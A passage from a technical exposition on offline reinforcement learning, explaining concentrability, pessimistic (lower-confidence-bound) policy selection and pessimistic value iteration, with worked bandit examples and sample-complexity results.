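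The requirement on π′ is reasonable, since an algorithm can hardly learn to match a good policy from a log with no information about it. The requirement on π̂ is harder to justify because the learned policy varies with the random log, so nobody can say in advance how well the log will cover it. Jiang and Xie explain that the usual solution is to assume the log covers every policy the algorithm might output. If the algorithm picks f from a class F, the log must cover the greedy policy of every function in F, and the assumption becomes all-policy concentrability.

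The condition is sometimes slightly weaker than its name suggests. For greedy policies, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a study of reward learning, proves a bound that counts only the actions that some function in the class ranks highest. If every function in the class ranked C below B, having only two pulls of C would do no harm. But in a flexible class, almost every action is ranked first by some function.

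The greedy rule needs the log to cover the policy it learns, and this requirement is not just a convenience of the proof. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that in a bandit problem, the greedy rule can keep a constant loss even when the best arm supplies over 90 percent of the log. In their example, the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other arms give 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

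Suppose such a log has 1,000 records, with 910 pulls of the best arm and one pull of each of ninety others. At least one of the ninety almost certainly gave a reward of 1. The greedy rule picks one that did and loses 1/4. The best arm's coefficient is about 1.1, and its estimate is exact, so the underestimation term is zero. The whole loss comes from overestimating the chosen arm, whose coefficient is 1,000. If the log instead had 10,000 records, with 9,100 pulls of the best arm and one pull of each of 900 others, the loss would be the same, but the chosen arm's coefficient would be 10,000.

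### Choosing by the lower bound

The overestimation term, divided by 1−γ, equals J_f(π̂) − J(π̂). It is at most zero whenever the estimate is no higher than the learned policy's return. This can hold without any data on the learned policy, because an estimate can always be made low enough. With rewards in [0,1], for example, an estimate of zero is never too high.

The learned policy is the best one according to f, so the advantage term is at most zero. Because f is pessimistic, it does not overstate the learned policy's return, so the overestimation term is also at most zero. The loss is therefore at most the underestimation along the comparison policy's path, and this underestimation is small if the log covers the comparison policy well.

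In a bandit, a pessimistic learner gives each arm a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is its estimated mean r̂(a) minus a penalty b(a) for uncertainty:

L(a) = r̂(a) − b(a).

It picks the arm â with the highest L. Suppose every arm's estimate is within b(a) of the true mean r(a). Then for any comparison arm a′,

r(a′) − r(â) = [r(a′) − L(a′)] + [L(a′) − L(â)] + [L(â) − r(â)]

≤ r(a′) − L(a′)

≤ 2b(a′).

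The second line holds because â has the highest lower bound, and that bound does not exceed â's true mean. The third line holds because the estimate for a′ is at most b(a′) below its true mean, and the learner subtracts another b(a′) to get the lower bound. The chosen arm's penalty does not appear in the result, however large it is.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))),

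where |A| is the number of arms and N(a) the number of pulls of arm a. An arm with no pulls gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages: the mean of n independent rewards in [0,1] is more than b away from its expected value with probability at most 2exp(−2nb²). With the penalty above, this probability is δ/|A| for each arm, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1−δ.

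For the three-arm log with δ = 0.05, the calculation gives:

| Arm | Pulls | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.548 | 0.6 |
| B | 98 | 0.7 | 0.156 | 0.544 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 1.094 | −0.094 | 0.2 |

The pessimistic rule picks A and earns 0.6, three times what the greedy rule earns from C. It earns 0.1 less than the best arm, B, a loss well within the guaranteed limit of 2 × 0.156 = 0.313. It also earns slightly less than the behaviour policy's 0.609, so correct lower bounds alone do not ensure an improvement.

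The choice between A and B is close. With the same estimates but 105 pulls of B instead of 98, B would have the higher bound. B would also have the higher bound if we accepted a 10 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent, which would raise the bounds to 0.552 for A and 0.555 for B. C would not be chosen in either case.

The concentrability coefficient enters through the number of pulls. The log contains about N/C^π′ pulls of the comparison arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if N is at least 8C* log(1/δ), the log has at least half the expected number of pulls of the best arm with probability at least 1−δ. Putting this into the penalty gives, with probability at least 1−2δ,

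r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2√(C* log(2|A|/δ) / N).

For B, with C* = 10.2, the limit is 0.442. This is looser than 0.313 because it allows for as few as 49 pulls. With the all-policy coefficient of 500, the same formula would give more than 3, which is useless when rewards never exceed 1.

The three-line proof does not require the goal to be a high average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and applies the same rule to measures of risk. If the error bounds hold for all policies at once, the loss again depends only on the optimal policy's error bound.

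### Greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules

Online learners often do the opposite and choose the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, r̂(a) + b(a). With valid penalties, similar three-line arguments give these limits on the loss against an arm a′:

| Rule | Choice | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | highest estimate | b(a′) + b(â) |
| Optimistic | highest upper bound | 2b(â) |
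| Pessimistic | highest lower bound | 2b(a′) |

Optimism works online because the learner pulls the arm it chooses and can use the result to correct a wrong estimate. In the three-arm log, the optimistic rule would pick C, whose upper bound is 2.09, and no new data would reveal the mistake.

Pessimism is not better in every case. If the best arm has the fewest pulls, the limit for the pessimistic rule is as large as the worst limit for the others. This explains the result in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) that optimistic and pessimistic rules both have the best possible worst-case loss in offline bandits, up to logarithmic factors.

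*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) treats the rules as one family, differing in how much of the penalty they add or subtract. It proves that no algorithm is best on every bandit. It then changes the criterion, weighting each bandit by how hard its optimal arm is to learn from the log. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal. The case for pessimism therefore depends on giving more weight to problems where the log contains good evidence about a good policy. That is a choice, though it seems a sensible one for logs of decisions by people who were trying to choose well.

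Maximising worst-case return also differs from minimising worst-case regret. Jiang and Xie make this point with a bandit like the following. Suppose the data place arm 1's mean between 0.5 and 0.6 and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.7. The pessimistic rule picks arm 1, which has the higher lower bound, but either arm could be 0.2 worse than the other. Choosing each arm with probability one half reduces the largest possible expected regret from 0.2 to 0.1. Someone who will be judged against the best arm in hindsight may therefore prefer to randomise, even though this lowers the guaranteed expected reward from 0.5 to 0.45.

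### Pessimistic value iteration

The obvious way to extend the bandit method to more than one state is to penalise each whole policy. Jiang and Xie consider subtracting an error bound proportional to √(C^π/N) from the estimated return of π. The bandit proof still works, but the learner needs C^π, which it usually can't determine from the log. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes a similar difficulty in one-step problems, where the pessimistic rule needs each policy's coverage coefficient and the size of the estimation error.

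Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), Jin and colleagues' algorithm, instead penalizes individual state-action pairs. When there are few enough states for a table, the penalties depend only on counts and known constants. Another method, which takes the lowest return predicted by any function that fits the log, is mainly of interest when there are too many states to treat separately.

Jin and colleagues state the algorithm for fixed-length runs without discounting. The version here discounts rewards and plans K steps ahead. Rewards after step K add at most γ^K/(1−γ) to any policy's return, which is less than 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and K = 100.

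Let V_k(s) be the estimated value of state s with k steps left, and start from V_0(s) = 0. For k = 1, 2, …, K, the algorithm carries out these steps:

1. Estimate the value of each pair from the log. Add the average recorded reward to the discounted average of V_{k−1} over the recorded next states, and call the result f̂_k(s,a).
2. Subtract the penalty: f_k(s,a) = f̂_k(s,a) − b_k(s,a). Replace negative values by 0.
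3. In each state, let π_k choose the action with the highest f_k(s,a), and let V_k(s) be this highest value.

The learned policy uses π_K at the first step, π_{K−1} at the second, and so on down to π_1. Ordinary value iteration is the same procedure without the penalties.

The guarantee requires the penalties to be valid. With probability at least 1−δ, the following must hold for all states, actions and steps at once:

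|f̂_k(s,a) − (r(s,a) + γE[V_{k−1}(s′)])| ≤ b_k(s,a).

This condition is easier to meet than a direct bound on the estimate's distance from the true value function. It concerns only the error of a single update from V_{k−1}, whether or not V_{k−1} is accurate.

### Why the estimates stay below the truth

Let Q_k(s,a) be the true expected return from taking action a in state s with k steps left and then following the learned policy. If the penalties are valid, we can show by induction on k that f_k(s,a) ≤ Q_k(s,a) for every state-action pair and every k.

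With no steps left, the estimate and the true value are both 0. Now suppose the claim holds with k−1 steps left. Then

f_k(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) + γE[V_{k−1}(s′)]

= r(s,a) + γE[f_{k−1}(s′, π_{k−1}(s′))]

≤ r(s,a) + γE[Q_{k−1}(s′, π_{k−1}(s′))]

= Q_k(s,a).

The first line holds because the penalty is at least as large as the error of the update. Replacing a negative estimate with 0 is safe because true values are never negative. The second line follows from the definition of V_{k−1}, the third follows from the induction hypothesis, and the last follows from the Bellman equation.

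With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm's estimate of its policy's expected return is therefore a lower bound on the true value. The penalties keep selection from inflating the estimate, as it does for a greedy learner, because they bound the estimation error for all state-action pairs at once, including those the policy uses.

### The loss along the comparison path

It remains to bound how far the estimates can fall below the comparison policy's true value. Let a′ be the action that π′ takes in state s. V_k(s) is the highest estimate in that state, so it is at least f_k(s,a′). The estimate f_k(s,a′) can be too low by b_k(s,a′) through error in the update and by another b_k(s,a′) through the penalty. Hence

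V_k(s) ≥ r(s,a′) + γE[V_{k−1}(s′)] − 2b_k(s,a′).

The true value of π′ satisfies the same relation without the last term. The gap between the true value of π′ and the estimate therefore grows by at most 2b_k(s,a′) at each step, plus the discounted gap at the next state. Following the gap along a run of π′, and using the fact that the learned policy earns at least its forecast, gives

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × E[b_K(s_0,a_0) + γb_{K−1}(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^{K−1}b_1(s_{K−1},a_{K−1})] + γ^K/(1−γ),

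where the expectation is over runs of π′. Apart from the small last term, the limit is twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path.

Jin and colleagues prove this without any assumption about coverage. If the log misses part of the comparison policy's path, the penalties there are large and the limit is loose, but it still holds. Coverage determines whether the limit is small. The penalty for a pair is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), and N(s,a) is about Nμ(s,a), which is at least Nd^π′(s,a)/C^π′. The log therefore has many records of the pairs that π′ visits often. Pairs with few records may have large penalties, but π′ rarely visits them, so they add little to the sum. For a deterministic π′ in a problem with S states, the average penalty along the path is at most of order √(SC^π′/N), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on γ.

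A two-step example shows how this differs from greedy planning. Let γ = 0.9. At the first step, the decision-maker goes left to state X or right to state Y and receives no reward. X has one action and Y has two, a and b. Suppose only the mean rewards at the second step are uncertain. The bandit penalty for three arms with δ = 0.05 then applies to them, and the first step needs no penalty.

| Pair | Records | Logged mean | True mean | Lower bound |
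|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.523 |
| Y, action a | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.345 |
| Y, action b | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The greedy learner values Y at 1.0 because of action b, so it goes right. It predicts a return of 0.9 but gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A bad estimate at the second step has changed its decision at the first. PEVI values X at 0.523 and Y at 0.345, so it goes left. It predicts a return of 0.9 × 0.523 = 0.47 and gets 0.54, the best possible return.

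Compared with the policy that goes left, the learned policy's loss is guaranteed to be at most twice the discounted penalty at X, or 0.14. The records of Y don't affect this limit, which would be the same whether Y's action b had a million records or none. The limit depends only on data along the optimal path, although the algorithm isn't told which path is optimal. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property.

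### Finding valid penalties

When every step uses the same records, Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the penalties. V_{k−1} is computed from those records, so its values at the recorded next states are not independent samples of a fixed function.

One solution is to increase the penalty until it holds for every function that V_{k−1} might turn out to be. Another, which Jin and colleagues work out for a more general setting, is to split the log into as many parts as there are steps and use a fresh part for each. If N_k(s,a) counts the records of a pair in part k, and the algorithm also caps its values at 1/(1−γ), then for a pair with at least one record the penalty

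b_k(s,a) = (1/(1−γ)) × √(log(2S|A|K/δ) / (2N_k(s,a)))

is valid for independent records, by the same reasoning as in the bandit. (|A| is now the number of actions in each state. A pair with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1/(1−γ).) The extra factor 1/(1−γ) reflects the larger range of returns. With 100 steps, each part has only a hundredth of the log. By the calculation of Jin and colleagues, splitting is worthwhile when there are few steps compared with the number of unknown quantities in the value function.

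Their theorem for value functions that are linear in known features also allows the behaviour policy to change during data collection, even in response to earlier results. It requires only that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the distribution set by the decision process, whatever happened before. If the logging system drops an arm after a few bad results, the estimate for that arm is still too low on average. The guarantee holds because their penalty is large enough to cover this error.

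### Any covered policy can be the comparison

Neither the bandit proof nor the PEVI bound uses the assumption that π′ is optimal. They hold for every comparison policy at the same time, so the learned policy satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ max over π′ of {J(π′) − 2 × (discounted penalties along the path of π′)},

up to the small term for rewards after step K. Nobody has to choose the comparison policy in advance or give it to the algorithm.

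This matters most when the log doesn't cover the optimal policy. Suppose again that C's true mean is 0.9 instead of 0.2, making C the best arm. The learner still picks A and falls 0.3 short of the optimum. The bound on its loss against C is more than 2, so it guarantees nothing, but the bound against A is still 0.103. For a one-arm comparison policy, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a corresponding result that holds on average over random logs, with that policy's coefficient C^π in place of C*.

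The comparison policy may also be random. Its penalty is then the average over the actions it takes, so a policy that rarely uses a poorly covered action can still have a useful guarantee. This applies to the behaviour policy too, but the guarantee still allows the learned policy to perform worse than the behaviour policy, so it does not ensure improvement.

### When the penalties are too small or too large

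The proof uses the penalties in two places, and they have opposite effects. A larger penalty makes it more likely that the lower bounds are valid, but it also increases the possible loss against the comparison policy. The three-arm log shows what happens if we multiply all three penalties by the same number:

| Multiple | Bound for A | Bound for B | Bound for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 1.000 | C |
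| 0.25 | 0.587 | 0.661 | 0.726 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.453 | B |
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.544 | −0.094 | A |
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.075 | −3.376 | A |

At a quarter of the full penalty, C's supposed lower bound is 0.726, far above its true mean of 0.2. The overestimation term is then positive again, and the learner makes the same mistake as the greedy learner. A single invalid bound can cause this, because the learner picks the arm with the highest bound, which is likely to be the invalid one. The bounds must therefore hold for all arms at once, which is why the penalty depends on the number of arms.

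Half the full penalty gives the best choice here. With that penalty, however, Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful limit on the probability of an invalid bound, so the result does not show that half is the right amount. It does suggest that the standard penalty is often larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every distribution of rewards in [0,1], including the most variable ones.

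Penalties that are too large keep the bounds valid but make them uninformative, so the choice depends more on the number of records than on the rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the rule picks the arm with the highest estimate when there is no penalty, and the most-played arm as the penalty grows without limit. Copying the most common decision works well if an expert produced the log, but can do badly otherwise. If A's estimate and true mean were both 0.3 instead of 0.6, the learner would choose B by a wide margin under the full penalty. At four times the full penalty, A's bound would be 0.094 and B's 0.075, so the learner would choose A even though it is worth less than half as much as B.

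In problems with many steps, excess penalties also add up. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 at every step of the comparison path allows a total loss of about 2, which is a fifth of the highest possible return. If the penalties are so large that step 2 sets every estimate in a state to 0, the algorithm has no basis for choosing among the actions there.

Count-based penalties allow only for random error, so they are too small whenever the log is misleading in some other way. In the earlier example of unrecorded severity, treatment B has a logged success rate of 0.7 but a true rate of 0.5 among all patients. With 10,000 such records, B's lower bound would be about 0.685, so the pessimistic learner would choose B. More data of the same kind would raise the bound further above the true rate.

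## How many samples pessimism needs

In a bandit, the pessimistic rule's loss is at most proportional to √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor. Another rule might lose less with the same log. A minimax lower bound limits the possible improvement by showing that every rule loses at least a certain amount on some problem in a given class. A rule is minimax optimal if its upper bound is of the same order as this lower bound.

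The table compares the two kinds of bound for problems in which the optimal policy's coefficient is at most C*. It leaves out constants and logarithms. The upper bound for MDPs comes from Li and colleagues, and the other bounds from Rashidinejad and colleagues.

| Problem | Loss of the pessimistic rule is at most | Worst-case loss of any rule is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
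| Bandit, 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |
| MDP | √(SC*/((1−γ)³N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

The log holds about N/C* records of the best arm, and the bandit rate is the typical error of an average over them. To see why no rule can do better when C* = 2, suppose that two arms each make up half of the log and their means differ by about 1/√N. That difference is too small to detect reliably from the log, so any rule will often pick the wrong arm. The coefficient is 2 whichever arm is best, so both versions of the problem belong to the class.

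This argument fails when C* is below 2, because the best arm then has more than half of the data, and only one arm can have that much.

### When the best arm has most of the data

If we know that the best arm's expected share of the log, p, is more than half, we can ignore the rewards and pick the most-played arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this rule's expected loss with N records is at most (2√(p(1−p)))^N. For p = 2/3, this bound is 0.003 with 100 records and less than 10^−25 with 1,000.

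The LCB rule converges much more slowly than the most-played rule here. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.50 and 0.49, and the log has 4,000 records of the better arm and 2,000 of the other. With δ = 1/N, the LCB rule picks the worse arm about 4 percent of the time. The most-played rule fails only if the better arm gets no more than half of the 6,000 draws, and the probability of that is below 10^−150.

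A larger penalty would help because it gives more weight to the counts, but it does harm when the best arm has little data. The table shows this for a penalty of √(L/N(a)) when the better arm now has 1,000 of the 6,000 records, so C* = 6. It gives how far that arm's average reward must exceed the other arm's before the LCB rule chooses it.

| L | Required lead in average reward |
|---|---|
| 5 (from δ = 1/N) | 0.04 |
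| 77 (the square root of N) | 0.15 |
| 6,000 (equal to N) | 1.35 |

With L = 6,000, the LCB rule can never pick the better arm, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of L gives the rule the best rate both at C* = 1.5 and at C* = 6. The most-played rule isn't a safe alternative either. In the three-arm log it picks A, and it would still lose 0.1 however many records we added in the same proportions.

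### From imitation to offline learning

With two or more states, the conflict disappears. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a single LCB penalty is minimax optimal in contextual bandits for every C*, up to logarithms. Its loss is of order

√(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N.

The S/N term comes from states that are missing from the log. If C* = 1, every record shows the best action, so the learner can choose a wrong action only in states with no records. A state with probability q is absent from the log with probability about e^(−qN), and a wrong action there reduces expected reward by at most q. The product q × e^(−qN) is largest at q = 1/N, where it is about 0.37/N, so the expected loss over S states is at most about 0.37S/N. The much faster exponential rate is possible only in plain bandits because they have a single state, which the log cannot miss.

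The square-root term comes from records of inferior actions. Optimal actions make up at least 1/C* of the log, so the other actions make up at most 1 − 1/C*. In some states, the best action's share of the log is at least ten times that of all the others combined. The penalties in the proof are large enough that the learner chooses the best action in these states, whatever the difference in reward. Each remaining state has probability at most C* times its best action's share of the log, and therefore less than 10C* times the combined share of its other actions. The total probability of these remaining states is therefore at most 10C*(1 − 1/C*) = 10(C* − 1). The usual estimation error matters only in these states, so the rate depends on C* − 1 instead of C*.

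With 100 states and a million records, the formula gives:

| C* | Square-root term | S/N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 1.1 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Ten times as much data reduces the loss tenfold at C* = 1, where the problem is imitation, but only about threefold at C* = 2. The two terms are equal when C* − 1 = S/N, which in this example means that at most one decision in 10,000 in the log is wrong. The imitation rate therefore requires a nearly perfect expert.

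These figures show how the loss scales, but the actual loss could be much larger. The penalty in the proof is √(2000 log(2S|A|/δ)/N(s,a)). With two actions and δ = 1/N, the penalty for an action with 10,000 records is about 2, twice the largest possible reward.

Copying the most common action in each state no longer works, even if C* is below 2. If C* = 1.1 and a state has probability 9 percent, the best action in that state may make up as little as 8.2 percent of the log, while an inferior action makes up 9.1 percent. Copying then picks the inferior action however large the log is, and the loss can be as large as 0.09.

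### Long horizons

In an MDP, the bounds also depend on the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Rashidinejad and colleagues, who first analysed pessimistic value iteration under single-policy concentrability, showed that about SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records are enough for a loss of ε. Their lower bound has (1−γ)³ in place of (1−γ)⁵, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

The fifth power of 1/(1−γ) comes from three choices. The Hoeffding penalty contains one factor of 1/(1−γ), and the loss adds up penalties over about 1/(1−γ) steps, which contributes another. Squaring the result to get a sample size gives the fourth power. Splitting the log so that each iteration of the algorithm has fresh data adds the fifth factor.

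Li and colleagues remove two of these factors. Their algorithm, a form of pessimistic value iteration called VI-LCB, uses the whole log at every step. They handle the resulting dependence between estimates and records with a leave-one-out argument, which compares each estimate with a similar one that doesn't depend on the records in question.

The other saving comes from a Bernstein penalty, which is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value. The variance of that value can be of order 1/(1−γ)² at a single state-action pair, but Chen and colleagues prove that its average along the optimal policy's path is only of order 1/(1−γ). The variances at successive steps can't all be large, because they contribute to the variance of the total return, which is limited.

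The result is a sample size of order

SC*/((1−γ)³ε²).

The required sample size depends on S and C* because the algorithm must find a good action in each state, from data that may under-represent that action by a factor of up to C*. It depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, since the algorithm doesn't need good data on the alternatives. The sample can even be much smaller than the S²|A| entries in the table of transition probabilities, so the algorithm can find a good policy from a log that is far too small to estimate the whole environment.

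Much of the work that closed the gap concerned undiscounted runs of H steps, where returns lie between 0 and H and N counts individual steps. Each step has its own transition probabilities, which adds a factor of H, so the optimal sample size is of order H⁴SC*/ε².

| Method | Sample size | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty | H⁶SC*/ε² | no range of ε |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | H⁶SC*/ε² | no range of ε |
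| PEVI-Adv | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε | ε ≤ 1/H^2.5 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning, reduced variance | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | ε ≤ 1/H |
| VI-LCB, Li and colleagues | H⁴SC*/ε² | every ε up to H |

Q-learning updates its value estimates one record at a time and never builds a model of the environment, which saves memory. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from each update:

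Q(s,a) ← (1−w) × Q(s,a) + w × (r + V(s′) − b).

The weight w and the penalty b shrink as the algorithm processes more records of the pair. Each update uses a single next state, so it is noisy. The improved version reduces the noise by keeping an older value estimate as a reference. It averages the reference over many records and uses the noisy updates only for the difference between the current estimate and the reference. This difference varies less as the two estimates get closer. PEVI-Adv applies the same idea to an algorithm that does build a model.

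Both variance-reduced methods reach the optimal rate only when the log is very large. For H = 20, S = 100 and C* = 2, PEVI-Adv needs about 10^14 records to reach that rate, and the Q-learning method needs about 10^10. By the same formulas, the optimal sample size is about 32 million for a loss of 1, or 5 percent of the highest possible return. Li and colleagues' result applies at that accuracy too.

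Yin and Wang's 2021 bound, as Shi and colleagues describe it, uses the occupancies of the optimal and behaviour policies directly, whereas C* keeps only their largest ratio. Such a bound is instance-dependent, meaning that it can be smaller on easier problems. Li and colleagues note that the range over which it is optimal depends on the smallest positive share of the log that any state-action pair has, which may be tiny.

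"Optimal" here refers to the order of the bound. Li and colleagues give explicit constants of about 3 million in the upper bound and 1/25,088 in the lower one, and they call these conservative. The theory therefore shows how the required sample grows with the horizon or the coefficient, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many records to collect.

Li and colleagues' bound covers the full range of accuracy, but it doesn't capture the full transition from imitation to offline learning, because it still falls only as 1/√N when C* = 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a faster rate, of order S/((1−γ)⁴N), when C* is within about 1/N of 1. For values slightly further from 1, they conjectured that the error of pessimistic value iteration depends on C* − 1, as in contextual bandits, and confirmed this in a three-step example. The proof for contextual bandits doesn't carry over directly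 because errors in the estimated values of later states can make another action look better, even when the best action has the most records.

### Is pessimism the only optimal rule?

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* challenges the idea that these results favour pessimism over other rules. If the number of pulls of each arm is fixed and any arm can be the best, every rule has a worst-case loss of at least order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of pulls. The greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all achieve this order, up to logarithms.

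This is consistent with the greedy rule failing when C* is small, because the two results concern different classes of problems. A limit on C* excludes bandits whose best arm is rare in the log. With fixed counts, these bandits remain in the class and determine the worst case. In the three-arm log, n_min is 2, so the worst-case loss is of order 0.7 under any rule. The greedy rule's loss of 0.5 is below that, but the loss from almost any other choice would be too.

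No rule is best on every bandit, so comparing the rules on individual bandits doesn't show which is best overall. The proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* uses only two arms. Suppose a rule picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is higher by some margin. Increasing the margin makes errors exponentially rarer when arm 1 is best, but more common when arm 2 is. Any rule that does nearly as well as possible on one bandit is therefore far from the best on the same bandit with its arms swapped.

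An argument for pessimism is that its data requirement is easier to meet. The pessimistic rule needs many records of one good arm, whereas the optimistic rule needs many records of every arm that is worse than some good arm, so that it can rule them out. Suppose we choose m of k arms at random, give them unlimited data, and pull every other arm once. The pessimistic rule then has a lower upper bound than the optimistic rule unless the well-recorded arms are exactly the m worst. This exception occurs in one of the 252 possible choices when k = 10 and m = 5, but in half of them when k = 2 and m = 1.

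Simulations with 100 arms are consistent with this comparison. Pessimism did better when the log concentrated on the best or tenth-best arm, and optimism did better when the log rarely contained the good arms.

In real logs, the well-recorded actions aren't a random selection. Competent people tend to choose good actions more often, so the case for pessimism is stronger when they made the decisions. It is weaker if they avoided good actions for reasons unrelated to reward, such as the price of a treatment, but the logs would then contain little evidence that those actions are good, and choosing them optimistically would be a gamble.

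### Faster rates for regularised objectives

All the square-root rates above correspond to sample sizes that grow as 1/ε². Several papers from 2025 and 2026 obtain 1/ε instead by measuring the loss against a different objective, so halving the loss takes only twice as much data.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract a charge for departing from the behaviour policy:

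J_η(π) = J(π) − (1/η) × KL(π‖π_β).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)). A small η keeps the policy close to π_β. The policy that maximises J_η has a simple form:

π_η(a|s) is proportional to π_β(a|s) × e^(ηr(s,a)).

Substituting this formula into the objective shows that the regularised loss of any policy is exactly

J_η(π_η) − J_η(π) = (1/η) × KL(π‖π_η).

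Near its minimum, KL grows with the square of the difference between the policies. A small reward error changes the policy in proportion, so the loss grows with the squared error, which falls as 1/N. For example, with two equally common arms whose means are 0.6 and 0.4, and η = 2, the regularised optimum picks the better arm with probability 0.599. If we estimate the gap between the arms as 0.3 instead of 0.2, the probability rises to 0.646 and the regularised loss is 0.0023. Halving the error reduces the loss to 0.0006, about a quarter as much.

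The log must cover π_η, which is usually a mixture of several actions. Its coverage coefficient is always finite when the penalty is relative to π_β, and is at most e^η when rewards are in [0,1]. Earlier proofs of the 1/ε rate nevertheless required all-policy coverage, and the three-arm log shows why. Without pessimism, the learner uses C's inflated estimate of 1.0 in the formula for π_η, so it repeats the greedy rule's mistake as the regularisation weakens. C's probability is 0.2 percent in the log, but the learner raises it to 9 percent at η = 10 and 79 percent at η = 20.

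Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimates before applying the formula. If no estimate is too high, the regularised loss is at most η times the average squared error under π_η, so the log needs to cover only this policy. This gives an upper bound on the sample size that is proportional to η/ε and to a measure of how poorly the log covers π_η. Their lower bound grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient of π_η, which can be smaller than that measure, so the two bounds don't match exactly.

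Some other divergences, such as the χ²-divergence, penalise rare actions so strongly that the coverage condition disappears. The χ²-divergence is based on the squared difference between π/π_β and 1. If we use half of it as the penalty in the three-arm log, with η = 20, the learner gives C a probability of only 1.8 percent even without pessimism. Zhao and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for such penalties with no coverage coefficient, which is possible because the target policy itself stays close to the log.

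Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/ε rate to Q-learning over H steps. With |A| actions and C_η as the coefficient of the regularised optimum, they prove these sample sizes, up to logarithms:

| Method | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Without pessimism | η × e^(ηH(H+1)) × H⁸S\|A\|C_η/ε |
| With pessimism | η × H⁷S\|A\|C_η/ε |

Pessimism is thus not needed for the 1/ε rate, but without it the bound soon becomes useless. For H = 10 and η = 1, the exponential factor is about 10^48. Setting η = 0.01 reduces it to 3, but then no action can be more than about 10.5 percent more likely than under the reference policy, which leaves little room to improve.

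The coverage the log needs depends on the reference policy, which in this work may differ from π_β. The regularised optimum gives some probability to every action the reference policy can take, so the log must include all of those actions in every state the regularised optimum can reach. If the reference policy is uniform over all actions, the log must contain every state-action pair that any policy can reach.

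The 1/ε rate is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bounds, which concern ordinary return. In the example with two equally common arms, the regularised optimum earns 0.52 on average, while always choosing the better arm earns 0.6. A larger η brings the regularised optimum closer to the best policy. In a contextual bandit, the gap in ordinary return between the two is at most log(C*)/η, so reducing it to ε requires η to grow as 1/ε. The sample size in Zhao and colleagues' bound is proportional to η/ε, so it then grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

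## Coverage with function approximation

When an algorithm stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, good coverage is enough, because each estimate improves as records of that pair accumulate. In large problems, most states appear in the log once or never, so the algorithm relies on a restricted function class F. Its success depends on both what F contains and what the log covers.

### Realizability and completeness

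Realizability means that F contains the function to be learned. If the algorithm learns optimal values, F must contain Q*, the value function of the optimal policy. If it evaluates candidate policies, F must contain Q^π for every candidate π.

A function class F is Bellman complete under π if, for every f in F, the one-step update r(s,a) + γE[f(s′,π)] is also in F. Algorithms that learn Q* use the best next action in this update instead of π's.

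The following example has one action and γ = 0.9. State s gives no reward and leads to X or Y with equal probability. X gives a reward of 1, Y gives a reward of 0, and the run ends after either. The log covers all three states, with 80 percent of its records at s and 10 percent each at X and Y.

| Function | s | X | Y | Its update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | (0.45, 1, 0) |
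| Flat guess | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.45, 1, 0) |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

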